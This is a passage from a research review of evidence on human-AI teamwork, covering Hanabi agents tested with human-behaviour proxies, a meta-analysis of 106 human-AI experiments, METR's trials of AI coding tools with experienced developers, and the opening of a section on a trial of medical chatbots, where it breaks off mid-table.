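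Meta's results show that the error can be large. The baseline agent averaged 23.2 points with the clone it had trained with, but 16.7 with the 56 testers. The gap arises partly because the agent had adapted to that particular clone, and partly because a clone that always makes the most likely human move leaves out many human slips. Playing with copies of itself, Meta's clone averaged 19.7 points, almost four more than the people it had learned from.

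*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes an older test of an "off-belief" agent, a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which seven agents played with 21 people. Kantack's own agent won with an average of 16.5 points, about 4 more than the "off-belief" agent, which therefore averaged about 12.5. That is far below the 21.0 that Off-Belief Learning achieved with the proxies. However, the contest may have used a different version of the agent, and not all of its players had learned the H-group conventions as the proxies had, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the proxies.

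Kantack's agent trained with a model of a single person, Kantack himself, based on 376 of his decisions. The model matched his move in 64% of them, close to the challenge proxies' 63%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Kantack tuned his model on the same decisions used to test it. Still, the agent's success with 21 strangers suggests that a useful training partner does not have to represent a whole population. A partner used to rank agents must meet a higher standard, because its errors can change which agent comes first.

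The most recent results with the proxies are from Chirra and colleagues, dated 30 November 2026. They also tested agents paired with Will-Hanabi, a bot that hanab.live players wrote to follow their conventions. They asked language models to write programs that play Hanabi, in some cases first giving the models a description of the beginners' level of the H-group conventions. They then trained hybrid agents through self-play, with a reward for agreeing with such a program.

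| Agent | With the challenge's proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, original implementation | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Best hybrid agent | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Both test partners represent the same community, but Off-Belief Learning's results with them are very different. With the proxies, it scores slightly higher than the language model's first program, but with Will-Hanabi it scores almost ten points lower. Reading the conventions improved the language model's program's score with Will-Hanabi by more than five points but did not help with the proxies.

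One possible reason is that Will-Hanabi follows one fixed set of rules, while the proxies learned from players who combine many conventions, and then became more robust through self-play. Experienced human players may well fall between the two, since they know the rules but can notice when a partner does not know them. On this evidence, the hybrid agents are the safest choice because they do well with both partners.

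Chirra and colleagues obtained these scores outside the challenge's registered one-time test. They ran 1,024 games for each pairing and tested several versions of every agent, far more than the public limit allows. Their co-author Jakob Foerster also helped create the challenge. The team did not test any agent with people, and they warn against taking the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans.

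To validate the proxies, researchers could have people play with the same agents without knowing which is which, then check whether the agents rank in the same order as they do with the proxies. Meta's experiment suggests that they should do this separately for beginners and experts. The proxies learned only from players who follow the H-group conventions, so even if the rankings matched perfectly for those players, that would not show how well the agents play with someone who has just learned the rules.

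## The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

An experiment with one AI system and a few dozen volunteers is weak evidence about human-AI teams in general. A meta-analysis pools many such experiments to estimate an average effect and look for why results differ. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average team did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The gain over people alone is well supported. The loss against the better of the two appeared again in a 2026 update on generative AI, but individual results vary so much that the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will do.

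### Selecting and combining the experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases in July 2023 for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included original experiments, published in English in peer-reviewed venues, that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments. Many of the experiments tested several versions of a system or measured several outcomes, so the analysis covers 370 comparisons.

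In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People chose between options or estimated a number in 336 of the 370 comparisons, and created something, such as a text or an image, in the other 34.

To compare minutes, error rates and quality scores, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

g = correction × (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

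Small samples tend to exaggerate the ratio, and the correction offsets this. The correction factor is about 0.98 for two groups of 20 people. If a team averages 78% against a baseline of 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, g is about −0.2.

The same loss in accuracy can produce different values of g, because the standard deviation depends partly on how many items the test has. Vaccaro and colleagues mention one study that used 15 images and another that used 500. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On 15 images, luck raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 13 points, so a 5-point loss gives g ≈ −0.4. On 500 images, luck adds little to the standard deviation, and the same loss gives g ≈ −0.9.

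Comparisons from the same experiment are also not independent. If three versions of an assistant share one comparison group, and that group performs poorly by chance, all three versions look good. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error, variation within experiments, and variation between experiments. They also calculated standard errors that allow for shared participants. The precision of the average then depends more on the number of experiments (106) than on the number of comparisons (370).

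### An average over very different results

Human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with a pooled effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better on average than people alone, with a pooled effect of +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The table also splits the results by whether the person or the AI did better alone.

| Comparisons | Team against person alone | Team against AI alone | Team against the better of the two |
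|---|---|---|---|
| All 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| 249 where the AI was better alone | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| 121 where the person was better alone | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |

The average team beat the weaker of the person and the AI by 1.14 standard deviations, so the headline result does not mean that teams did worse than both. The average team also scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the AI alone, but this difference was not significant (interval −0.03 to 0.62). That estimate combines large gains over weak AI systems with losses against strong ones, so it does not support adding a person to a strong system.

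The results are far more spread out than the confidence interval, which describes only uncertainty about the average. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7%, which means that chance error among participants accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results. They estimate that the true effects have a variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and +1.9, and about 42% are positive. Similarly, 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks (44%) favoured the team over the better of the human and the AI alone.

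### Why it matters who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest difference between tasks where the AI did better alone and tasks where the person did better alone. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one of the included studies, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

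A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that synergy is measured against a different baseline in each group. Where the person is better alone, the person is the baseline, so synergy and augmentation are the same comparison. (The table gives 0.46 and 0.40 because a separate model produced each column. When Vaccaro and colleagues fitted models to these 121 results only, both came to 0.39.) The AI helped people in both groups, and helped them more where it was better alone. But there the team had to beat the AI's own score to show synergy, and that score was about 0.74 + 0.53 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations above the person's. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI added 14 points to people's accuracy on hotel reviews and 9 on birds, yet only the bird team showed synergy.

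Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions for synergy in yes-or-no decisions. The team's final decisions must fix more of the AI's errors than they add, and the same must hold when they are compared with the person's own answers. In clinical data, the researchers found a "dominance trap", in which an AI that far outperforms people discourages them from correcting it. A better AI also leaves fewer errors to correct, so people must be more selective about overruling it.

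Most of the variation remains unexplained even after this split. Among the 249 results where the AI alone outperformed the human alone, I² is 98.1% and the variance of true effects is 1.25, no smaller than in the full set. The same bell-curve calculation implies that about a third of the true effects in this group are positive.

The evidence on task type is thinner. Decision tasks had an average synergy effect of −0.27, while creation tasks had +0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two is significant (p = 0.006), but the gain in creation tasks is not significantly different from zero. Task type was also not randomly assigned, so creation studies may differ from decision studies in other ways, such as how good the AI was.

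### The better of two measured scores

Taking the higher of two measured averages as the baseline makes the test stricter than it looks. Suppose the person and the AI are truly equal, and each measured average has an independent standard error s. The higher average can be written as

higher average = midpoint + half the gap between the two.

When the human and the AI are equally good, the midpoint of their measured scores is right on average, but the higher score is above that midpoint by half the gap between them. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the difference between the scores has standard deviation s√2, and the average size of the gap is s√2 × √(2/π) = 2s/√π. Half of that is s/√π, or about 0.56s. A team that is exactly as good as both partners will therefore appear to fall short of the higher score by about 0.56s on average.

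Machine-learning researchers know this problem well, because some learning programs must estimate the value of the best available action. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) proves that the highest sample average overestimates the true maximum, and *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that no general unbiased estimator exists. One partial remedy is to use half of the data to decide which partner is better and the other half to measure that partner's score. This avoids the overestimate, but it sometimes picks the wrong partner, which makes the baseline slightly too low.

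Vaccaro and colleagues compared each team with whichever partner had the better measured average, and their methods include no correction for the overshoot. The overshoot probably explains only a small part of the loss they reported. With 30 people per group, s is about 0.18 standard deviations. If every experiment were an exact tie, the overshoot would be about 0.10, nearly half of the reported loss. But it falls to 0.2s when one partner's true lead is s, and to 0.05s when the lead is 2s. Most of the loss comes from experiments in which the AI led by a wide margin on average.

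The baseline is also demanding because it assumes that someone choosing between a person and an AI knows which will do better. A manager who has to guess may pick the worse of the two, and the team might still do better than that choice.

### Missing studies and rare errors

Egger's test checks whether small studies report larger gains than big ones, which tends to happen when researchers publish favourable results more readily. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this pattern for synergy (p = 0.44), but clear signs for augmentation (p = 0.002). They did not adjust the estimates, arguing that correction methods can themselves distort results. The gain of 0.64 over people alone may therefore be too high, though publication bias is unlikely to account for all of it. If the synergy estimate were also biased towards favourable results, the true value would be worse than −0.23.

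The average synergy estimate did not depend heavily on any single result, experiment or paper. It stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out each one in turn. These checks cannot correct for the tasks researchers chose, which may not resemble how people use AI at work.

According to the referee reports published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the first version of the paper covered only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. After the first round of review, the researchers dropped those experiments and expanded the review to 74 papers. A later referee asked for separate heterogeneity figures for the two groups in the table above, so readers can see how much variation remains within each group.

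The most important objection was to the use of average performance. One referee pointed out that people often supervise AI in high-stakes work to catch rare but serious errors. Suppose an AI gets 98 of 100 cases right, and one of its two errors would be fatal. A supervisor who corrects the fatal error but spoils three harmless cases reduces accuracy to 96%, and may still be well worth having. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added a discussion of measures that weight errors by severity, but they could not tell from the pooled data how often people catch such errors. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against human oversight where a few errors matter much more than the rest.

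### Did participants have a chance to learn?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, December 2025, revised August 2026) reanalyses the experiments and argues that they gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In the typical study, participants had one session with no practice, answered about 30 questions and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this feedback in any condition.

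The reanalysis compares results with and without feedback by averaging over many statistical models, including some that allow for publication bias. The table shows 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Results included | Number | Synergy effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
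| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The evidence that feedback matters overall is weak. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36, meaning the data are only about twice as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it does not. For studies with AI explanations, the Bayes factor is 21, which is strong evidence of a difference between studies with and without feedback. This would make sense if people need to see the right answers to learn which explanations to believe. It could also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations.

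But none of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues added other study features to the model one at a time, and the effect directions stayed the same, but this check covers only the features they recorded. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback also come from very few studies. The counts need checking too, because they add up to 172 results with explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues list 142.

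Of the 98 results with feedback, 36 came from one 2021 paper by Bansal and colleagues. Its participants judged product reviews or answered questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,621 of them, treating both the people and the questions as samples. In that analysis, the team's advantage over its better member generalised to new questions in both review tasks but not in the LSAT task. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The teams gained by following the AI when it was right, and feedback had evidently not taught people to catch its mistakes reliably.

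Berger and colleagues also examined three datasets with results for each question in order. People learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals about its reliability, but not otherwise. This learning can bring a team up to the AI's level. To exceed it, people also have to learn where the AI fails, but outside the laboratory they may find out the right answer late or never.

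### Experiments with language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their work in October 2026 with *AutoAnalysis*, for which they used AI agents to search for studies of generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. The agents found 420 eligible papers with 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative |
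| Team against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons behind the synergy estimate | 370 | 171 |
| I² for synergy | 97.7% | 93.8% |

This conceptually replicates both averages, but not independently, because the same researchers used the same statistical model and the same better-of-two baseline. The synergy estimate comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies of generative AI did not test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains significant. Small studies again reported larger gains over people working alone.

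Errors by the AI agents are another possible weakness. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company audit further samples of 30. That model's decisions matched 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With samples this small, the checks could easily miss a moderate error rate.

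The findings about what makes teams work changed more between the 2024 analysis and the 2026 update than the averages did. Explanations made no significant difference in 2024, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). Dividing a task into separate parts for the person and the AI was associated with better synergy in the update (p = 0.031). The earlier analysis had only four such results, too few to establish an association. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these analyses as exploratory.

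Medical reviews report similar average results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Evidence on clinicians using language models is still sparse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies but could pool only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. The pooled estimate was 1.59 times the accuracy of clinicians alone, but the interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the models improved or reduced accuracy.

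Individual experiments show that synergy with language models is possible. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. The paper reports a synergy of 24 percentage points, but this is the gain over people alone, which this report calls augmentation. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, unlike in Bansal's study, where the AI gave one-way advice. Everyone worked alone first, but an additional analysis with a second solo phase suggests that practice does not explain the gain.

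In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order. A conventional planning program made a recommendation, which a language model could revise before the person decided. The three together scored 0.534, about 10% above the better of two alternatives, one without the person and one without the language model. Resampling the participants gave p = 0.0001. The better-of-two bias cannot explain this gain, since it makes the team's gain look smaller. But the experiment used only three fixed patterns of demand, so the result is much stronger evidence about new participants than about new inventory problems.

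### Using the average for current systems

When the 2024 paper came out, MIT Sloan told readers that human-AI combinations work best where people outperform the AI, and in creating content, particularly with generative AI. The first claim accurately describes past experiments, but it applies to fewer tasks as AI improves. The claim about creating content relies on a gain that was not statistically significant in 2024. In the 2026 update, people and AI performed about equally well alone on creation tasks, which makes synergy easier to achieve but does not show that teams achieve it. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves suggest giving each partner the parts of a task it does best. The update provides some support for this, but it still needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

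The average of −0.23 should not be applied to a current system, because even within the original data the results depended heavily on the technology. Experiments with simple statistical models averaged −0.59, while those with deep learning averaged −0.02. By year of publication, the estimates were −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. The 2026 update makes it unlikely that this rise was steady progress towards synergy. The update's own average covers peer-reviewed studies, which often test models that are out of date by the time the results appear.

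A newer model can change the result in either direction. If it is much more accurate, people may introduce errors by overruling it, and the loss could grow. If it explains its reasoning in a conversation and people can check that reasoning, they may catch errors they would have missed in a single line of advice. Neither average shows which of these will happen with a particular model and task, but researchers can find out by running an experiment that also measures how well the AI does alone.

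## Software developers: practice, selection and changing tools

In a randomised trial in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it had saved them time. The trial is good evidence about its 16 developers and the tools they had then. METR's next trial, with newer tools, pointed towards a time saving, but by then so many developers disliked working without AI that METR no longer trusted the comparison.

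### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features as part of their normal work.

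Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, at about two hours per task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

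The order of these steps matters because AI can lead a developer to write longer code or to split one job into three, which raises counts of output even if no more work gets done. Here the outcome was the working time for a task the developer had already described, including time spent on any changes after another developer's review. Developers reported these times themselves, but screen recordings support them. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by self-report.

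Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 for tasks with AI allowed and 0 for the others, so e^b is the ratio of time with AI to time without it. The estimate was 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differ by 34%, but developers had also forecast somewhat longer times for the tasks that happened to be in the AI group (116 minutes against 106).

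### What the developers believed

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecasts by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After weeks of using the tools, the developers still overestimated how much AI helped by 39 percentage points. They were reasonably good at judging tasks in general, as their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with actual times. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to save the most time.

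One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Developers may also mistake less effort for less time. Some said that work with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and check it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions.

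Overconfidence may have caused part of the slowdown. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed that it was making them slower could have stopped using it.

### Many tasks, but few people

Sixteen people would be far too few for a between-participant design. Suppose METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, and that developers' average times vary with a standard deviation of 30%. By chance alone, the two groups would then typically differ by about

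30% × √(2/8) = 15%,

nearly as much as the measured effect, no matter how many tasks each person completed. METR's within-participant design cancelled most of these differences, and the forecasts removed much of the remaining noise by adjusting for the size of each task. The precision of the result therefore depends mainly on the 246 tasks.

Counting each task separately is therefore less of a problem here than counting each game was in the 2019 *Overcooked* study, which compared different groups of people. It can still overstate precision if AI helps some developers and slows others. When Becker and colleagues checked for this, standard errors that grouped tasks by developer gave a similar interval, and resampling developers as well as their tasks gave a somewhat wider one.

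The 16 developers were not a representative sample, and these calculations don't correct for that. All of them knew their projects very well, and people who relied heavily on AI may have declined to take part. AI slowed an estimated 12 of the 16, but some of these individual estimates rest on very little data, because the number of tasks each developer completed ranged from 2 to 28. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

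A forum post, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, tries to quantify this limit. It treats the measured effect as the sum of an average effect across many possible studies, a deviation particular to this study, and chance error. A single study can't show how large such deviations usually are, so the author took that figure from collections of medical and economics trials. Depending on the assumptions, the estimated probability that AI of that period slowed developers on average was between 66% and 79%. If coding trials vary as much as economics trials, the average effect could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. These ranges are rough because coding trials may vary more or less than medical or economics trials, but the METR trial's own interval is clearly too narrow for developers in general.

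### Had the developers practised enough?

Most of the developers had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before, so an obvious objection is that they were still learning the tool. METR gave each developer basic training in a 30-minute call and later sent tips. Becker and colleagues offer three further replies to this objection.

First, developers with and without earlier Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts. Second, the slowdown stayed about the same when the researchers left out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer. The second result is fairly weak evidence, because only 29 of the 136 AI-allowed tasks, from nine developers, remain when eight are left out. If those tasks vary as much as the rest, the margin of error is roughly ±30 percentage points, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate learning effect.

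The third reply is an analysis by hours of Cursor use, which found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Beyond 50 hours there was a time saving of about 25%, but that figure came from a single developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks moves the estimate for the experienced group to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to establish the effect of long practice.

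The study was also short. Each developer did roughly 20 hours of work with AI allowed, so a tool that slows developers down for the first 20 hours and speeds them up after that would have appeared only to slow them down.

Some evidence suggests that benefits grow over time, but none of it comes from studies that randomised how much people practised. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports that the benefit of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, increased over months of use. People who found it useless may have stopped using it, which would raise the average benefit among the remaining users. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median time saving of 30.7% among developers who used AI to add a feature to a web application, and an estimated 55.9% among habitual users. This part of the study was observational, so the habitual users may have differed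 in other ways.

### Skills that fade

A short trial can also miss a cost. If people lose the ability to work without AI, the benefit of AI will seem to grow even though they get no faster with it. Suppose a job takes a developer 10 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, a saving of 20%. A year later, the same developer still needs 8 hours with AI, but now needs 13 without it. The measured saving has risen to 38% only because the baseline has got worse. (Random order cannot correct for this, because the change happens over months and affects every session without AI.)

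Becker and colleagues raise this possibility themselves when discussing experienced Cursor users. The forum post *Cyborg evals* goes further and argues that it is now mostly impossible to measure how long a task takes an engineer without AI, because almost all engineers depend on it.

Experiments on learning only partly support the concern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin in which professional engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The paper also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations.

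In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. Those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items per minute in the last phase, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often. All three experiments concern new skills over short periods, so they do not measure whether a developer with ten years' experience gets worse after a year of using AI.

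### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a programming task largely by themselves. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and again randomized whether AI was allowed on each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe the results as an unreliable signal of how AI now affects productivity.

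| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates differs significantly from zero. The change between the trials is harder to attribute to chance. If the estimates for the original 16 and the returning 10 were independent, a difference this large would have p ≈ 0.02. Better tools are an obvious explanation, but the returning developers had also gained months of extra practice, and the six who did not return may have differed from them.

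The main problem was selection. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without.

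Random assignment cannot correct for developers holding back tasks, because it applies only to the tasks they submit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it cuts the total from 200 hours to 160, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the trial covers 70 tasks, and AI cuts their total from 140 hours to 130, a measured saving of about 7%.

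METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. Their forecasts in the first trial were mistaken, but the slowdown was steadily smaller on tasks where they forecast larger savings, so the tasks they held back were probably ones where AI helps more. It is less certain that the developers who refused to take part would have gained more than the rest, since enthusiasm for a tool is weak evidence of its benefit.

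Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they cannot use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks are easier and AI looks worse than it is. Timing also became unreliable because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. In the 2025 trial, however, the number of unfinished tasks was similar in both conditions, seven without AI and six with it, excluding 24 that developers deliberately dropped for other reasons.

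### Why larger trials found gains

The largest randomised evidence on developers comes from experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, each of which gave a random subset of its developers early access to GitHub Copilot. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined data on 4,867 developers from these experiments and found that the tool increased completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves, and the researchers analysed the data.

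That standard error gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%, slightly wider than METR's interval from 16 people, because the companies compared different developers with one another. But the larger study covers a much wider range of developers, so it supports broader conclusions.

The two results need not conflict. Less experienced developers gained more from Copilot at these companies, while METR studied people who knew their code extremely well. In METR's data, the slowdown was larger on tasks developers already knew how to do.

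The studies also measure different outcomes, and the estimated benefit depends heavily on which one the researcher counts. The company experiments counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. A developer can raise this count by splitting the same work into more pull requests. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists two other outcomes from the same experiments, a 14% increase in code updates and a 38% increase in how often developers compiled their code into a runnable program.

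The kind of task can matter even more. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), freelance programmers all wrote the same small web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. This is a standard exercise that probably resembled much of the model's training data. A Google trial with 96 developers, summarised by Borg and colleagues, used a more realistic task and found a 21% speedup, but this was not statistically significant after adjustment for the developers' skill and familiarity with the task.

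Even a real increase in coding may not lead to more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and estimated that, by the time they had autonomous agents, AI had raised the number of saved code changes by 180%. The gain shrank sharply at later stages of production. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar loss across 718 firms and traced it to review, which took longer and led to more revisions when developers used agents. Both studies are observational, but they point to a gap in METR's measure, which counts the developer's time but not the reviewer's.

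### Measuring tools that people will not give up

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and should not be used as an estimate for current ones. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at one of them. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The assessment was not an experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

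Surveys are the easiest replacement for a trial, but they measure beliefs. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a data dashboard that would once have taken days but matters little to the project.

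About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Subtracting the 39-point gap found in 2025 to correct such surveys would be a mistake, because the estimate comes from only 16 developers using early-2025 tools. METR knows of no other study that compared self-reports with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure. The gap does show that confident and experienced users can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time.

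METR has considered several ways to redesign the trial. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But it would probably drive away more people, and it would be less precise than comparing each developer's work with and without AI.

A third option is to give everyone the same task. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Participants could not hold back tasks, and nobody had to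 work without AI. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it cannot show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

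## Medical advice from chatbots: simulated patients and real people

In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, three language models working alone named a relevant medical condition in about 95% of test cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, and a comparison group without the chatbots did better. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the chatbots appeared far more helpful than they had been with real people. Other studies have found similar errors with simulated customers, though some simulations rank AI assistants in roughly the same order as people do.

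### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues released the trial as a preprint in 2025 and published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). Each participant imagined being the patient, then said which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance.

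The 1,298 participants all lived in the UK. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026) explains that the researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their choice. The last group, whose members could use a search engine, is the baseline for measuring uplift.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the results for the models and their users. Bean and colleagues report a result of 47% for the comparison group.

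| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using a model | under 35% | about 44% |
| People using other sources | 47% | similar to people using a model |

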